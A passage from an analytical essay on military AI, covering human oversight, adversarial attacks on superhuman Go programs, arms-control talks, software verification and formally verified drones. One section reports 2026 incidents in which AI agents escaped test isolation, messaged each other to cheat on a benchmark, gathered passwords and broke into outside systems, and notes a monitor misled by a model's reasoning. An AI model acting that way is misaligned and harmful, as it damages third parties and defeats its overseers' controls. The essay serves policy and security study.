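Later writers have asked whether people still exercise that judgement in practice. Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) challenges the assumption that a person's presence is a sufficient safeguard, since people tend to hand their thinking to machines. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that AI targeting can overwhelm commanders' ability to check targets and narrow their judgement by reducing complicated situations to numerical thresholds.

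Some of this is a matter of staffing. Giving each of the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran an hour of one officer's attention would have required about 42 officers on duty at all times. A large headquarters could provide them, although an hour would still be too long for targets that move within minutes. If an officer approves every suggestion without thinking, the software becomes more autonomous without becoming more intelligent.

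Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT was released, and mainly about statistical prediction. Current models can also compare aims and explain a choice, which looks more like judgement, so this part of the objection to the strong version is now weaker. People still have to decide what a war is for and answer for how they fight it, but that limits the authority an army gives its machines more than their intelligence.

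Unpredictability is a more practical obstacle. If a program misidentifies a vehicle, soldiers can in principle check the result and engineers can retrain it. An article from the US Army War College points out that trust is harder to establish when a language model helps with intelligence analysis or planning. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that people's decisions under stress are opaque too, and that machines can at least record which options they rejected. But it still identifies insufficient predictability as the real ethical problem.

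General models also need much more testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. A model with 50 different uses would need 15,000, and the count would start again whenever its maker changed it. Kane and Chaudhry warned that if nobody has identified where a model fails, soldiers learn to distrust it and then stop using it.

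### Weaknesses that come with learning

An adversarial input is designed to make a learned system fail. An attacker with a copy of an image-recognition network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer, make the most useful changes and repeat the process. A soldier may still see a tank in the altered picture, while the network classifies it as a tree. Painting a pattern with the same effect on a real tank is harder, because the angle and the light keep changing.

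Even very strong programs can have such weaknesses, as researchers showed in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained to beat KataGo, which played far better than any human. The attacker won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not recognise the danger in time. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

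Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. After further training that took 8% of the computing used for the defence, however, the attacker won 92% of the time.
- The researchers put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing.
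- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. It lost to the same kind of attack.

The defences helped a little. Attacks became harder when the defended program searched further ahead before each move. But an attacker still won 56% of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2024 that used a very deep search.

Those Go programs are now outdated, and newer results on other games are also mixed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an attack that removes some of a learning program's available moves, much as jamming removes a drone's radio link. Training with randomly missing moves reduced the program's loss by about a quarter, but a second defence that also used random removals did not help.

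An army whose software has such a blind spot has a reason to want broader understanding, since a human novice can easily learn to protect the ring of stones. But KataGo became superhuman at Go without that understanding, so pressure to win more often does not necessarily produce general ability. The army might do better to add a different kind of sensor, use several different models or have a person check the result.

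### Security tests that reached real systems

General AI agents failed in a different way in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during security tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this to attempts to cheat on a difficult test. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages and divided up the work. The test had 898 tasks, and 93% of those the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents collected passwords and access that might be useful for other tasks, as Omohundro's drives would predict.

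Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a Claude model also took unauthorised actions online in a separate British government test, where testers had deliberately given it internet access. Other companies reported incidents too.

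In its fuller assessment, Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one incident, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitoring program would have missed that incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goals beyond their assigned tasks. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

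These failures happened partly because general models find methods nobody planned for, which is also what makes them attractive. When a narrow guidance program cannot find its target truck, the drone misses, but a general agent that cannot finish its task may look for a solution on somebody else's network.

The failures do not seem to have slowed the Pentagon's adoption of AI. In a January 2026 strategy, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports. Alignment here means getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. The strategy required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Hegseth also said that barriers such as testing and evaluation would count as operational risks, according to Air University.

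On 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its account, the Pentagon announced that it had added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher and confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The two sides had fallen out months earlier over limits Anthropic wanted to place on the use of Claude, so the move was not a response to the break-ins.

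The portal had long been planned and is for the whole department, so its expansion is weak evidence about weapons. There was also some caution elsewhere. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed some of its training and that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. The commander of Army Cyber Command said the command had not let any agents take risks by themselves. The incidents may therefore have more effect on how much freedom armed forces give general models than on whether they buy them.

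### Racing and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the fear of falling behind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes effort away from the race, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 if a team does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

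Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. The trailing team's expected payoff is therefore just under s − d if it overtakes, and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is better when s is greater than d/e. The leader knows this, so it can't choose a safety level above d/e without losing the race. The results for a lead of 0.2 are as follows.

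| Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A larger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. Adding teams or, surprisingly, giving them better information can make it more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two teams that know both skill levels run an average risk of 67%, compared with 50% if they know neither. The leader's average lead is only 1/3, and if both teams know how close they are, the leader has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead.

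Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagreed about a similar question in their 2025 papers. Kreps thought the greatest danger was a long period in which states misjudged one another's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage thought that speed led companies and countries to neglect safety. The model supports Brundage on accidents but leaves out the wars caused by miscalculation that worried Kreps.

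In his memo, Hegseth ranks the risks as a team with high enmity would. But the model assumes one winner and a disaster that harms everyone. Those assumptions fit a race for superintelligence much better than the competition in drones. A guidance program that mistakes a bus for a truck may kill the passengers, but it does not destroy the army that built it, and a rival can copy a successful drone within months. The 2026 break-ins fall between these two cases, because they harmed outsiders and embarrassed the companies without ending the race. A company or government can therefore learn from such failures, which the model does not allow for.

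### Why cyber agents are more general than drones

The attackers in the 2026 cyber cases used general language models, while most AI-guided drones carry small networks trained to recognise or follow a few kinds of object. The main reason is that an agent attacking a connected network can use a model in a distant data centre, whereas a jammed drone can use only a model it carries on board.

YOLOv5, the recognition program found in Russia's V2U drones, comes in standard versions with roughly 2 million to 87 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. These versions fit easily on a small computer. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and normally has to read all of them to produce each word or part of a word. If the drone's computer can read 100 gigabytes a second, that takes 0.7 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres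 per second would travel 14 metres in that time, and 280 metres while the model produced a 20-word answer.

Smaller general models are much faster. One with 2 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, could produce a word in a hundredth of a second on the same computer. It would hold less knowledge and be worse at reasoning than the models that run in data centres, but the gap may narrow as small models improve.

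Small networks also suit drones because they can run on cheaper processors, and an attack drone destroys its computer along with the target. A $10,000 processor would add $10,000 to the cost of every strike, while the same processor in a data centre could run 10,000 cyber attacks for a dollar each.

The work of cyber agents also differs from that of drones. A general model learns a lot about computer networks from the programs and manuals in its ordinary training data, but there are far fewer public pictures of camouflaged military vehicles for it to learn from. Each network an agent enters is different, while following a truck over the last kilometre is much the same task each time. An agent can also often try again after a mistake, but a drone can't once it has flown into a wall.

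These differences do not depend on whether the target is physical or digital. Maven helps to plan air strikes, but it can use a general model because planning happens at headquarters, with plenty of computing power. The hidden agents that the US Army wants for isolated networks would face limits closer to a drone's. Dubber and Lazar (2025), summarised in MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, pointed out that military cyber agents could copy themselves and spread their computing across many machines, which a drone cannot do. They also argued that such agents could be very dangerous without being superintelligent.

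So far armed forces have mostly used general AI where civilian companies already sold it and there was enough computing power to run it. In the cases from Ukraine and from cyber attacks, nobody is known to have built a general model because an enemy had defeated the narrow ones. Front-line drones may provide a better test once capable general models can run on cheap modules. If armies facing heavy jamming and deception then adopt general models sooner than civilian drone makers do, that would be evidence that enemy countermeasures make general models more useful than narrow ones, but it would not show that military competition leads to superhuman intelligence.

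## Could arms control halt the trend?

A state that keeps its drones and cyber agents simple while its enemy improves its own may lose battles. States use arms control to avoid this problem, since each can agree to hold back if its rivals do too. No treaty in force limits how intelligent a weapon or an intrusion program may be. The rules diplomats discussed in 2026 would mostly restrict what armed forces do with intelligent machines, so the machines could keep improving even if every state obeyed.

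### Why some agreements last

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, published by the American think tank CNAS, reviews attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties. It finds that states want an agreement when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. The agreement has a better chance if the rule is simple, armies can obey it during a war, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and few states have to take part. Legal force made little difference, and fear that the enemy would respond in kind mattered more. Countries broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War but have kept some informal agreements.

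The survey also lists six properties that the legal scholar Sean Watts thought made a weapon easier or harder to regulate. The table uses them to rate one arms control success, one failure and the drones in Ukraine. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Property | Effect on regulation | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Submarines against merchant ships, 1930s | AI-guided attack drones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
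| Effectiveness | Harder | Low | High | High under jamming |
| Novelty | Mixed record | New | Fairly new | New |
| Wide deployment | Harder | Almost none | Most large navies | Both armies in Ukraine |
| Wounds that army doctors can treat | Harder | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Disruption of the balance of power | Powerful states try, but rarely succeed | Low | High | Possibly high |
| Notoriety | Easier | High | High | Growing |

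In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. The ban also defined the weapons by what they were designed to do rather than by their technical details, so it did not go out of date as lasers improved. It has held, although Scharre and Lamberth noted that being blinded is not obviously worse than being killed.

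The rule on submarines was much harder for navies to follow. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine had to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room for them, and it lost its main protection when it surfaced to stop a ship. The ship might then ram it, fire on it or radio for help. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had let navies keep submarines but forbidden the most effective way to use them. CNAS suggested that a complete ban might have worked better.

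AI-guided drones look more like the submarines than the lasers. They are useful, armies already have them, and their wounds are much like those from other explosives. A complete ban on military AI is also impractical, since "no AI" is a far less clear rule than "no gas" and would cover software that schedules repairs. A narrow ban on one especially alarming use is more likely to succeed, and diplomats have been trying to write one.

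### The Geneva talks

The laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) on the subject. By 2023 the experts had agreed on a non-binding recommendation that states limit the types of target such weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

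Later that year the members asked the experts to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and voluntary guidelines. The Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

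The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

This definition concerns autonomy, not intelligence. It would probably cover the drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, because software made the final choice of target. It would probably not cover the Bumblebee near Borysivka, however good its machine vision, because the pilot marked the building first. A state could therefore obey a total ban on such weapons and still improve its drones' ability to recognise vehicles, ignore decoys and find their way without satellites.

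The definition is also hard to apply to a network. Suppose one drone photographs a vehicle, a program at headquarters identifies it as a rocket launcher, and a second drone attacks it. Ten minutes later, other machines may be doing each job. Earlier drafts counted only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. The chair thought the new wording meant much the same as the old. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it is not necessarily possible to determine in advance which combinations qualify. Read literally, the text might even cover a sensor that is merely able to feed information to an autonomous weapon.

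The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a treaty. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) already provides a framework. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. Most participating governments replied that those laws had not been designed for automated targeting.

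On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement there even if most others support it.

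The CCW's review conference met three weeks later and ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft at about two that morning still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold favours a treaty and writes for a publication of Lex International, an advocacy group, but the final wording supports his account.

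The members agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

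At best, a binding CCW rule will not exist before late 2028, and the United States or Russia can still block one. The convention's members last adopted a new protocol in 2003. States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the countries building most of the weapons would probably stay out. Some members might also leave if they felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

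### Norms for cyber operations

Cyber weapons are regulated even less. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations. That December, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. UN members have since reaffirmed the norms, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them.

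The norms restrict which targets states may attack, so they would not limit machine intelligence even if every state followed them. Using a more intelligent AI agent to break into a defence ministry, for example, would not in itself violate the norm on critical infrastructure.

A narrower agreement between two countries appeared to do slightly better. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Outsiders could at least count the intrusions that victims detected, although a drop might mean that the spies had stopped or had become harder to detect.

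Export controls restrict trade in the tools themselves. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added controls on systems used to build, deliver and command intrusion software. Security researchers complained that the wording could stop them from testing their own networks or telling a foreign company about a flaw. In 2017, the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

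These controls can make it harder for a surveillance company to sell a finished product to a foreign police force. They would have done little about the Chinese attack framework ARTEX, because China is not a member of the arrangement and the controls generally do not apply to freely available software. Each member also enforces the controls through its own laws, so one member may license a sale that another would refuse.

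Russia has raised cyber arms control at the UN since 1998, and in 2011 it proposed a code of conduct with China and two other states. American governments have consistently rejected a cyber arms treaty. Their officials have argued that existing international law already applies, that nobody can define a cyber weapon because testers and attackers use the same code, and that nobody could verify a ban. They have also objected that Russia and China use the term "information security" to include control over what people read, so a treaty might help governments justify censorship.

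These arguments suit a country with powerful cyber forces, and in 2026 the US Army was seeking its own offensive AI agents. The objection about verification is still a good one, whatever the motive for it.

### Why inspectors cannot easily check software

Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physical properties that, unlike software, cannot be changed by typing a command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing.

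The software that makes a drone intelligent is stored as a file. Russia's V2U drones use a program called YOLOv5, and even its largest standard version takes up only about 174 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, a small part of an ordinary memory card. If a technician needs one minute to load the file into a drone, 100 technicians can load it into 10,000 drones in an hour and 40 minutes.

Suppose a treaty allows drones that follow a target a pilot has chosen, but bans drones that choose their own. Both kinds need a camera, a processor and a program that recognises vehicles. The permitted version waits for the pilot's approval before it attacks, and the banned one attacks without it. The difference might be a single setting, so the owner could show inspectors the permitted version and install the banned one the next day.

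The main difficulty is that owners can keep banned software off their drones during an inspection, not that there are too many drones to check. If 5% of a fleet carried the software, inspectors who checked 60 drones chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But an owner who deletes the software on two hours' warning, or keeps it on a server until war begins, can reduce that chance to zero.

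Inspectors could instead record a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. A matching hash on the next visit would show that the file was the same, but the drone could still hold a second file, or its owner could have put the original back only for the inspection. If the drone's own computer reports the hash, the owner might have programmed it to give the expected answer. Inspectors would need to remove the memory and read it with their own equipment, or seal it in hardware that detects any change.

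Inspectors who read the program's file would still not learn everything it could do, because researchers cannot yet translate a neural network's parameters into a reliable description of its behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for doing so have not produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Inspectors could run the program on thousands of test images, but its makers might have trained it to behave differently when it received a particular signal or reached particular coordinates.

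Hardware is a poor guide to military use, because the small Nvidia computers in Russian drones also run robots and industrial cameras. Every army would have a supply of processors unless these computers were banned, which would hurt farms and factories.

Limits on cyber agents are even harder to verify, because there is no physical weapon to count and a copy can sit on any server. An inspection can also make an agent useless, because a rival that is shown the previously unknown flaw it exploits can patch that flaw within hours. An army would therefore have good reason to hide its most effective tools even if it meant to keep the agreement.

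Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe gave a general account of this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argued that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy. Contrary to the common view, they held that civilian uses alone do not explain why arms control fails, since almost every technology has them. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need a great deal of information to detect cheating. If the technology is also deeply integrated, that information exposes other military capabilities and companies' secrets. States must then choose between an agreement too weak to catch cheats and one too intrusive for them to sign.

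Arms control may be manageable when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, or when inspecting it would expose secrets, as long as it doesn't have both problems. Battleships were easy to tell from civilian ships, so a treaty could limit them without inspectors going below deck. Uranium centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, but they stand in a small number of plants, where inspectors can work without seeing the rest of the country's industry. Machine intelligence has both problems. The same model may write a company's accounting software and search an enemy's network, and anyone who inspected it closely could learn how to copy or defeat it.

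The difficulty also depends on what states choose to limit. If they worry about swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with no intelligence. Inspectors would then need to find weapons instead of reading code. CNAS points out that Cold War treaties did something similar, limiting whole classes of missile because it was easier to see a missile than to learn whether its warhead was nuclear. But armies would have to give up far more than the weapons states were worried about, and neither Ukraine nor Russia would give up its small drones during the war.

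### What could states limit and check?

The proposals differ both in how well rivals could check them and in what they would do to machine intelligence.

| Limit | What rivals could check | Likely effect on machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Results of strikes, code in captured weapons | None, or a small increase |
| Operating time and area | Battery size, routes stored in wreckage | Less need for broad ability |
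| Records of human decisions | Sealed logs, after a disputed strike | Limits autonomy only |
| Numbers of weapons | Large weapons, but hardly small ones | Probably an increase |
| Large-scale training compute | Big data centres | Slower growth of general models |

A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank would be a permitted target, but a petrol station would not, even if soldiers sometimes refuel there. Some weapons can be inspected during a war. Ukrainian officials could read the list of target types in the Zaporizhzhia drone because nobody had encrypted it, though a state that feared exposure would encrypt the next list. A strike on a bus would be weaker evidence of a violation than such a list, since it might result from an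 error rather than a forbidden instruction.

A rule of this kind would save lives if armies obeyed it, but it would also tend to make the weapons they still used more intelligent. A drone that may attack tanks but not buses, and must hold off when people are nearby, needs better perception than one that may attack anything warm.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (draft, December 2025) would have restricted how long and where an autonomous weapon operates, and how many attacks it makes by itself. These restrictions limit how many situations the weapon can meet that its designers did not foresee. A drone flying at 20 metres per second and searching a strip 500 metres wide covers 18 square kilometres in half an hour, but only three in five minutes. Planners can check three square kilometres beforehand for schools and friendly troops, so the drone needs less ability to cope with surprises.

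Limiting where and for how long a drone may search is one of the few restrictions that could reduce the demand for intelligence, at least during the mission. Investigators could compare a recovered drone's stored route with the permitted area and estimate its maximum flying time from its battery. But the software that stops the search after five minutes is as easy to change as any other software, and even a drone with a small battery could search for its whole flight.

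The same draft would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This comes closer to limiting learning than any of the other proposed rules. It might rule out a drone that learned during a flight to treat a new kind of vehicle as a target. It would barely affect the war in Ukraine, where most of the learning happens between missions.

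If a treaty required a person to approve each attack, a state would have to prove afterwards that somebody had done so. In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that the control station save what the operator saw and ordered, calculate a hash of that record and deposit the hash with a treaty organisation. The record would stay secret unless someone questioned the attack. The state would then have to produce the record, and one invented later would not match the hash.

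The method reveals little about how a weapon works, so it eases the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe described. It cannot show that the operator thought before pressing the button, and one officer approving a target every few seconds would produce perfect records. A state could also deny that a disputed drone was its own. Jamming is another problem because an operator who has lost contact cannot approve anything. Armies could comply by having the operator approve the target before the link failed, as the Bumblebee's pilot did, and giving the drone enough intelligence to stay on it. The rule would therefore restrict autonomy but might encourage armies to develop better guidance.

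**Numbers of weapons.** States have long experience counting missiles and bombers. Inspectors could probably count uncrewed aircraft that need a runway, but not small drones, which Ukraine makes by the million.

Even an effective cap on the number of weapons could make them more intelligent. If simple drones hit 15% of the time, an army limited to 1,000 drones gets 150 hits. Guidance that doubles the hit rate gives it 300. Without the cap, it could get the same result by buying 2,000 simple drones. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, navies similarly competed by building the best cruisers that the treaty allowed. In the simulation by Wilmes, limits on autonomy instead led the two nations to compete on numbers.

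Limiting the calculations used to train a model would act on intelligence more directly than any of the other limits. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations. If each chip carries out 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and might draw around 40 megawatts, as much as a town. Rivals could look for the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors could ask what the chips were doing. CNAS's four approaches to verification are restrictions on computing infrastructure, intrusive inspections, rules on physical characteristics and rules on observable behaviour.

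The limit would barely affect drones, because a handful of chips can train a program to recognise trucks. It would mainly affect the general models behind cyber agents and military planning, so it matters more to the strong version of the argument than to the weak one. It would not remove models that already exist, and better training methods would weaken it over time. If researchers cut the computing needed to train the same model by two-thirds each year, after three years the run would need only about 1,100 chips, which would be much easier to hide.

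A treaty to halt the trend would mostly restrict civilian companies. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and change their products much faster than diplomats can negotiate. A government that signed such a treaty would give up economic growth as well as weapons, so it would need a much stronger reason than fear of better drones.

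### The case for acting early

Altmann, a German physicist, has for decades advocated preventive arms control, which means assessing a military technology and banning its most dangerous uses before armed forces deploy it. At that stage there are no weapons to scrap, and no generals' careers or factories depend on them. The laser ban is a good precedent because the states that accepted it gave up something they had hardly begun to use.

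Altmann and Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, argued for arms control on autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They were particularly worried about two fleets of autonomous weapons watching each other in a crisis. Each side would have programmed its machines to react quickly, since the side that waited might lose them. Nobody could have tested the two fleets together, because rivals do not share their software. A false alarm could then cause one side's machines to fire, and the other side's would fire back before anyone could intervene. If the fleets were ten kilometres apart, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second would arrive in about 33 seconds.

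On this view, a treaty could be worthwhile without stopping every advance in AI. It could preserve time for people to decide between a warning and an attack, and each side would gain from the other's restraint even if it distrusted the other's motives. Supporters can answer the objection about verification by citing the 1925 ban on using poison gas, which most states have observed even though it had no inspectors. Even partial compliance would reduce the number of machines that select human targets.

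The argument about accidents is strong and applies even if the machines never become very intelligent. But the comparison with gas is less comforting than it looks. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, so their government can threaten to reply in kind. After a drone strike, the victims usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, unless someone can read the drone's memory from surviving wreckage. Gas also became less useful as armies acquired masks, whereas jamming, the usual countermeasure to drones, makes autonomy more useful.

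It is also too late to prevent much of the technology. Drones that complete an attack without a radio link are in mass production, and spies and criminals are already using AI agents. Kott's 2018 plans for the battlefield assumed that combatants would obey a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but eight years later diplomats had not agreed to negotiate one. Prevention might still work for weapons that armies have discussed more than used, such as large swarms that assign their own targets, weapons that keep learning during a mission, and cyber agents that copy themselves between networks without contacting their operators.

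Bans on those uses would remove some of the reward for building machines that can plan and learn on their own in combat. Armies would still want software that sees through camouflage, finds flaws in networks and helps staff plan operations, and a treaty based on human control would allow such software. The best argument for preventive arms control is therefore that it could make intelligent weapons less likely to start or widen a war, even if it does not stop them from becoming more intelligent.

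## What else could slow or redirect the trend?

Unlike a treaty, some measures do not require a rival's agreement. Governments can remove the flaws that intelligent attackers look for, restrict the supply of chips, threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, or limit what their own armed forces use.

### Proving that flaws are absent

An AI agent cannot find flaws in software that has none, however clever the agent is. Formal verification can show that certain kinds of flaw are absent. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A proof-checking program checks each step. Testing alone cannot establish this, because even a program that reads a single 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them a second would need about 585 years.

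DARPA tested the method on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013 a "red team" of professional hackers attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by engineers on the project, reports that the hackers gained enough access to crash it or send it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers had been confident it was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

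One computer flew the helicopter, and another, the mission computer, communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The mission computer's software was one large program, so an attacker who broke into any part of it could reach the rest. The engineers first ran this program on seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do). They then split the program into compartments joined by a few narrow channels. They rewrote the parts that handled navigation, encryption and messages from the ground, but left the camera software and its flaws unchanged.

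The seL4 proofs guarantee that a program in one compartment cannot change anything in another unless the system's settings allow it. An attacker who took over the camera could therefore send false data to the navigation software, which checked that data, but could not send commands to the flight computer.

Fisher says in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that the red team testing the new version had the source code and attended design meetings. The team spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. DARPA then gave it full control of the camera compartment, but it could not get out. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in flight, with people on board, and added a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flying, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

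These attackers probably knew more about the helicopter than a real enemy would, but they had only six weeks, and a foreign intelligence service could spend years on the problem. The proofs apply even to attacks nobody has tried yet, but they did not cover the whole aircraft, and the engineers acknowledged having no overall proof of its security. They had also excluded radio jamming from the start. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens drones protected in this way.

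The trial is still a clear exception to the idea that resistance favours more intelligent machines. Like a drone on a fibre-optic cable, the helicopter became much harder to defeat without becoming any more intelligent.

### What proofs cost and cover

Proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, estimated that designing, building and verifying it took about 25 person-years, and that a second attempt would take fewer than ten. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives the cost as just under $400 per line of code, two to three times that of a similar kernel without proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand.

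AI agents can now write most of a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions plus computer rental, and uncovered ten bugs.

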